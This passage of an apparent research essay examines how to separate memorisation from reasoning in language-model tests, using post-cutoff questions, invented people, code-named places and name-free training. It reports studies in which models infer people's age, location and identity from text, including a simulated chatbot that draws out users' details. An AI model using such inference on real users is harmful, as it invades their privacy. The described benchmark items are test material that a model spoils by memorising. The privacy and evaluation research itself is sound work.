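A drop in score is good evidence of memorisation only if the study has matched control names and a large enough sample from after the knowledge cutoff. Matched names prevent most of the confusion that placeholders cause, because the text still reads normally and each person or company keeps a distinct name. They also leave the surrounding figures and dates in place. A study can measure the remaining cost of replacing names on events from after the cutoff, where the model has no outcomes to remember, and subtract it:

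*M* = (drop before the cutoff) − (drop after the cutoff)

Here *M* means only memory of the outcomes. General knowledge of a company, such as its size, helps equally in both periods, so it cancels out.

Wu and colleagues used placeholders instead of matched names, but their estimates show why the second sample matters. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of a downgrade rises for each standard deviation increase in the score.

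| Transcripts | Original text | Placeholders | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 5.6 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| After the cutoff | 6.1 | 4.7 | 1.4 |

Subtracting the drop on the later transcripts from the 1.8-point drop on the earlier ones leaves 0.4 points, which is probably too small to distinguish from zero with these data. A researcher who had only the earlier transcripts might attribute the whole 1.8 points to memory.

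The subtraction is valid only if, memorisation aside, replacing names lowers scores by the same amount in both periods. This might not hold if, for example, the later texts contain more figures or describe less familiar companies. Comparing the same companies in both periods, as Wu and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

The later sample also has to be large, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn that small samples cannot distinguish skill from memory. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 55%, but memory raises it to 60% on older events. Even with an unlimited number of older events, a researcher would need about 780 newer ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With only 100 newer events, the margin of error on the model's accuracy would be about plus or minus ten points, twice the difference memory makes.

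## Testing with targets the model cannot know

Events from after a model's knowledge cutoff work well as targets in finance tests, where the model only has to predict whether a price or credit rating will fall. They are unsuitable when the answer is a name, because a model can't name a person or place it has never encountered.

A recovery task with an unfamiliar target has to supply the name outside the passage, for example through a search tool, in a list of candidates, or in a reference file.

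### Recent facts

*LiveBrowseComp* begins with a closed-book test of BrowseComp, in which six models answered from stored knowledge alone, without search tools. Each model had four attempts at each question. The best, MiniMax M2.5, got 44.5% of the questions right at least once, and the worst, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got 20.4%.

These scores are generous, because one right answer in four attempts is enough. If every question were equally hard, a model with a 13.7% chance on each attempt would reach 44.5%:

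1 − (1 − 0.137)<sup>4</sup> = 0.445

Some questions are easier than others, so MiniMax's accuracy on a single attempt was probably somewhere between 13.7% and 44.5%.

The prompt told models to check each clue against what they knew and then commit to an answer, so they may have worked out some answers rather than memorised them.

The researchers then tested models that could search but couldn't find support for the right answer. They used BrowseComp-Plus, which covers a subset of the BrowseComp questions and labels the documents that support each answer. They removed the supporting documents and left the irrelevant ones, along with some that look relevant but don't help. The table shows the share of questions each model got right at least once in four attempts.

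| Model | No tools | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with this search tool than with no tool. The paper's explanation is that models search mainly to confirm their guesses, and drop a correct guess when the search doesn't confirm it.

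The two columns may not cover the same questions. The runs with blocked evidence used the BrowseComp-Plus subset. The paper describes the closed-book runs as covering BrowseComp in one place and BrowseComp-Plus in another, and gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro two closed-book scores, 20.4% and 22.5%. A difference of 2.1 points would explain only a small part of the average drop of 19.9 points.

The difference in instructions matters more. Only the closed-book prompt instructed models to make their best guess when uncertain. The usual search prompt required rigorous research, cross-checked sources and a note of any uncertainty. When a model ran out of steps, another prompt forced an answer, but it too required one based on the information gathered. A model that found nothing and declined to answer would have followed these instructions and received no credit. Counting the refusals, or adding the instruction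 to guess, would show how much of the drop came from the prompt.

The researchers also traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries used information from the model's own reasoning instead of a retrieved document, and the share rose above 60% late in the search. When a search returned a supporting document, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. This fits the paper's explanation, but a solver with no idea of the answer would also have to come up with its own search terms. Tracing human searchers' queries in the same way would show whether half is unusually high.

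LiveBrowseComp tied each question to a fact from the previous 90 days so that guessing from memory would be useless. It started from databases of news, films, video games, software flaws, sports results and earthquakes, filtered to remove widely reported events because models can pick up major news within days through later training. Checkers then looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and dropped a question if they found substitutes for every recent page.

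Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on average, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points, but the drops calculated from its scores range from 13.8 to 35.8 points and average 28.6. Human searchers solved about the same share of both sets, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the whole drop. Part of it could come from the search service, which all the models shared and which may cover obscure recent pages poorly.

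The researchers also conclude that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict performance. The rank correlation between scores on BrowseComp and on the new questions is 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. Much of this difference comes from one model, DeepSeek v3.2, which ranked last on BrowseComp but sixth on the new questions. Without it, the published scores give a correlation of 0.92, and the same three models are in the top three on both.

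When a question asks about facts more recent than the model's training data, the model can't recall the source or associate a cue with an answer it learned in training. It could still guess correctly, for example on one printed question whose answer is the year 2020. A right answer also doesn't show that the model used every clue, because it may have stopped at a page that matched only two of them.

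The protection is also temporary. The 90 days ended in the first half of 2026, and a model that trains on later web pages may learn the facts, or even the published questions and answers. The researchers archive each version so that others can repeat their results, but anyone who tests a newer model has to run the closed-book test again. Replacing the questions is expensive because people write and check each by hand.

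### Invented people

Privacy researchers have a different reason to avoid real targets. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could infer personal attributes, such as age, occupation and location, from what people wrote online. The model infers an attribute instead of a name, but as in a recovery task, the text often doesn't state the answer. GPT-4 correctly inferred 85.5% of 1,066 attributes from the comments of 520 real Reddit users.

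Real comments may be in a model's training data, although Staab and colleagues checked and found only a few memorised quotations and web addresses. The comments also contain personal information, so the researchers released 525 synthetic examples instead. The researchers also did not know the true answers. Their labels recorded what human readers had inferred, so a model that correctly disagreed with the readers would have lost marks.

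Researchers who invent a person know the correct answers because they chose them before anyone wrote the text. Staab and colleagues used 20 invented profiles to simulate a chatbot that tries to learn a user's location, age and sex during ordinary conversation. Testing this on real users would have been unethical. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, and the chatbot guessed correctly 59.2% of the time over 224 conversations.

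*A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger set, SynthPAI, of 7,823 comments written by language models playing 300 invented people in online discussions. GPT-4 inferred 76% of the attributes correctly. Across the models tested, accuracy was about ten points lower than on the real comments, but the models ranked in the same order. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to real people sometimes stating their age or location outright, which the simulated users were told not to do.

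Forty people tried to tell the synthetic comments from real ones and were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance. They labelled 81% of all comments human, so individual synthetic comments evidently look natural. Whole profiles are less realistic. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that SynthPAI's users have fewer and much shorter posts than real Reddit users.

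SynthPAI's comments are invented, so a model can't recall their source from before the dataset's release in 2024, though newer models may have trained on it. A model can still associate a single cue with the answer, because the answers are ordinary facts such as a city or an occupation. For example, one regional expression may be enough to identify a city. GPT-4 also wrote the profiles, so some of the clues may reflect a language model's associations, as in IRC-Bench.

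Another weakness of most invented profiles is that nobody can calculate how many real people share a made-up combination of details, such as age, occupation and home state. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) solved this by drawing the combinations from US census data. GPT-4.1 wrote texts about these people, such as transcripts of medical appointments. The researchers ran the texts through anonymisation software, then had GPT-4.1 infer whatever details it could.

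Krčo and colleagues counted a person as re-identified if GPT-4.1 recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details to narrow the candidates to an estimated fewer than five people in the United States. BrowseComp questions similarly combine details to narrow the candidates, but exactly one must remain.

When the texts stated the details in a standard form, the software reduced the re-identification rate from 100% to an average of 44%. When the texts only implied the details, the rate fell from 32% to 28%. Krčo and colleagues chose people for their unusual combinations of details, so these rates would be too high for the average American.

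In *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested anonymization software on 531 synthetic online texts and 144 real court judgments, and also found that implied details remained after masking. Even when the software had masked over 90% of the identifying phrases, it protected as little as 33% of the personal information from inference. They report the two kinds of text separately, which is useful because a model may have read the public court judgments in training.

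### Code names

A researcher can also keep a real target and replace its name with a meaningless label. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave five cities labels such as City 50337, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction between places, mostly between a labelled city and a known one. No statement revealed that City 50337 was Paris.

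A single distance, such as 11,800 kilometres from Santiago, can't identify a city because it fits every place on a large circle. A second distance usually leaves the two points where the circles cross, and a third shows which one is right. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the models couldn't rely on a nearby city. They also added random errors of up to 200 km, so that the models couldn't match a distance they had memorised. When asked to name the coded cities, the trained models gave the right answer 56% of the time.

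This is strong evidence that the models can combine information, but they did so during training, over thousands of statements, rather than while reading a passage. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt, GPT-3.5 did no better than their baseline. Writing out its reasoning might have helped the model, but they did not allow it.

The result also depends on the choice of cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered "Istanbul", even with distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues attribute this to a strong preference for well-known cities, and they used only famous ones in the main experiment. Imprecise distances are a less likely explanation, because the models could tell London from Paris, which are about as far apart as Ankara and Istanbul. The models needed more evidence to name the less famous city, as with Mary Louise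 Smith in the Montgomery example.

In *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records*, Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2026) used records from a New Zealand plant collection. Each record gives the coordinates of a find and describes the spot in words, such as "1 km east of Kauangaroa". They chose 365 places with at least three records each, replaced the place name with the code name "Kolombo", and asked GPT-5.1 for Kolombo's coordinates. The model's median error was 1.80 km, compared with 1.43 km for a conventional program that combined the distances and directions as probabilities.

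GPT-5.1 could answer without knowing the place, because the records supplied the facts it needed. But the masking left Fordell and the Whangaehu River in the Kauangaroa records, so a model that knows the area could locate the place from memory. The prompt included an instruction to use only the evidence provided, but models do not follow such instructions reliably. The label "Kolombo" was not quite meaningless either, since it resembles Colombo in Sri Lanka. Replacing every place name with a number, then comparing the results with a run on the real names, would show how much GPT-5.1's knowledge of New Zealand helped.

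A program could also do well here by averaging the three sets of coordinates, without reading the descriptions. For Kauangaroa, the average is about 0.8 km from the true position. GPT-5.1's printed answer is about 1.1 km away by the same calculation, although the paper reports its error as 0.8 km. This is only one place, but if averaging worked nearly as well for all 365, the test would provide little evidence of how models interpret phrases such as "1 km east of".

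### Models trained without names

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) removed names from the training data as well as the test. They trained pairs of small models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text with names replaced by markers such as PERSON184. They kept numbers and dates. A repeated name had the same marker within a document but not across documents, as in the masked CNN articles.

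The models trained on markers did little better than chance on factual questions when they had no passage to read, but they did better than the ordinary models when given a relevant one. The table shows results for a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 10 billion tokens.

| Task | Ordinary text | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 47.7 | 53.8 |
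| Answer search-style questions (Natural Questions) | 23.8 | 28.0 |
| Check a claim against evidence (FEVER) | 84.1 | 93.9 |
| Detect unsupported answers (HaluBench) | 68.1 | 77.2 |

Cohen and colleagues also had a search program supply the passages, which did not always contain the answer. The model trained on markers scored 44.9 on Natural Questions, compared with 35.7 for the ordinary model, and declined to answer 19% of the time instead of 11%. The paper describes the relative gains in this test as 20–25% on every dataset, but the gain on FEVER was about 6%.

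Cohen and colleagues conclude that a model without stored facts relies more on the evidence it is given. But the markers may also have made the questions easier. The model trained on markers saw them in the test passages too, and they show which names are people and which are places. When a question begins with "who", the model therefore has only a few markers to choose from, a shortcut much like those in the CNN articles. Cohen and colleagues report that the trend held when they varied the masking of the test inputs, which counts against this explanation. The most direct check would be to prepare the ordinary model for each test with the same masked questions.

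A model of this kind could not attempt IRC-Bench, because it has no names to recall. It could, in principle, read a file about several people in which markers replace their names, and pick the marker that fits a story. Software would then replace that marker with the real name.

The method doesn't remove all knowledge of people. The name-finding software missed 10–13% of names, and the text kept descriptions that fit only one person, such as "the 44th President". The method also gave different markers to "Barack Obama" and "President Obama", so a model might not connect facts about the same person. The largest models had only three billion parameters, and every model needed extra training for each test. Their scores show what a model can do without stored facts, but not how much a large commercial model uses the facts it has.

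### Six invented people and two cues

The following example is the author's own. It uses a reference file about six invented people, so a model can name the target even though the target was not in its training data.

| Person | Work | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Brin Talvo | Beekeeper | Harbour town |
| Dara Ostrel | Beekeeper | Mountain village |
| Ines Quarl | Baker | Harbour town |
| Juno Pellam | Baker | Mountain village |
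| Miro Veska | Piano tuner | Harbour town |
| Tam Hollick | Piano tuner | Mountain village |

The model reads the file and then this story:

*My neighbour came in carrying a veil, with one wrist badly swollen, and put a jar on the table. Through the open window we could hear gulls fighting over what the boats had brought in.*

The neighbour is Brin Talvo. The veil, the swollen wrist and the jar point to a beekeeper, and the file lists two. The gulls and boats point to a home by the harbour, and three people in the file live there. Only Brin Talvo fits both descriptions. The story and the file use different words for the work and the home, so matching words won't help. The model needs to know something about bees and harbours, but nothing about any real person.

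Changing either cue changes the answer. If the second sentence describes goat bells on a steep path instead of gulls, the neighbour is Dara Ostrel. If the gulls stay but the neighbour comes in with flour up to the elbows, it is Ines Quarl. A researcher can write six versions this way, one for each person, and compare the model's score with what a solver would get from each cue alone.

| Cues the solver uses | People left | Expected score out of six |
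|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 1 |
| Home only | 3 | 2 |
| Work only | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 1 | 6 |

A solver that used only the work and guessed between the two remaining people would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right. The researcher can shuffle the names between runs so that a preference for one name doesn't affect the score. Separate questions about each cue would show whether the model connects a veil and a swollen wrist with beekeeping.

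The file makes the task much easier than IRC-Bench because the model doesn't have to generate the candidates itself. A model could solve all six stories and still fail to name Claudette Colvin from a description of her arrest.
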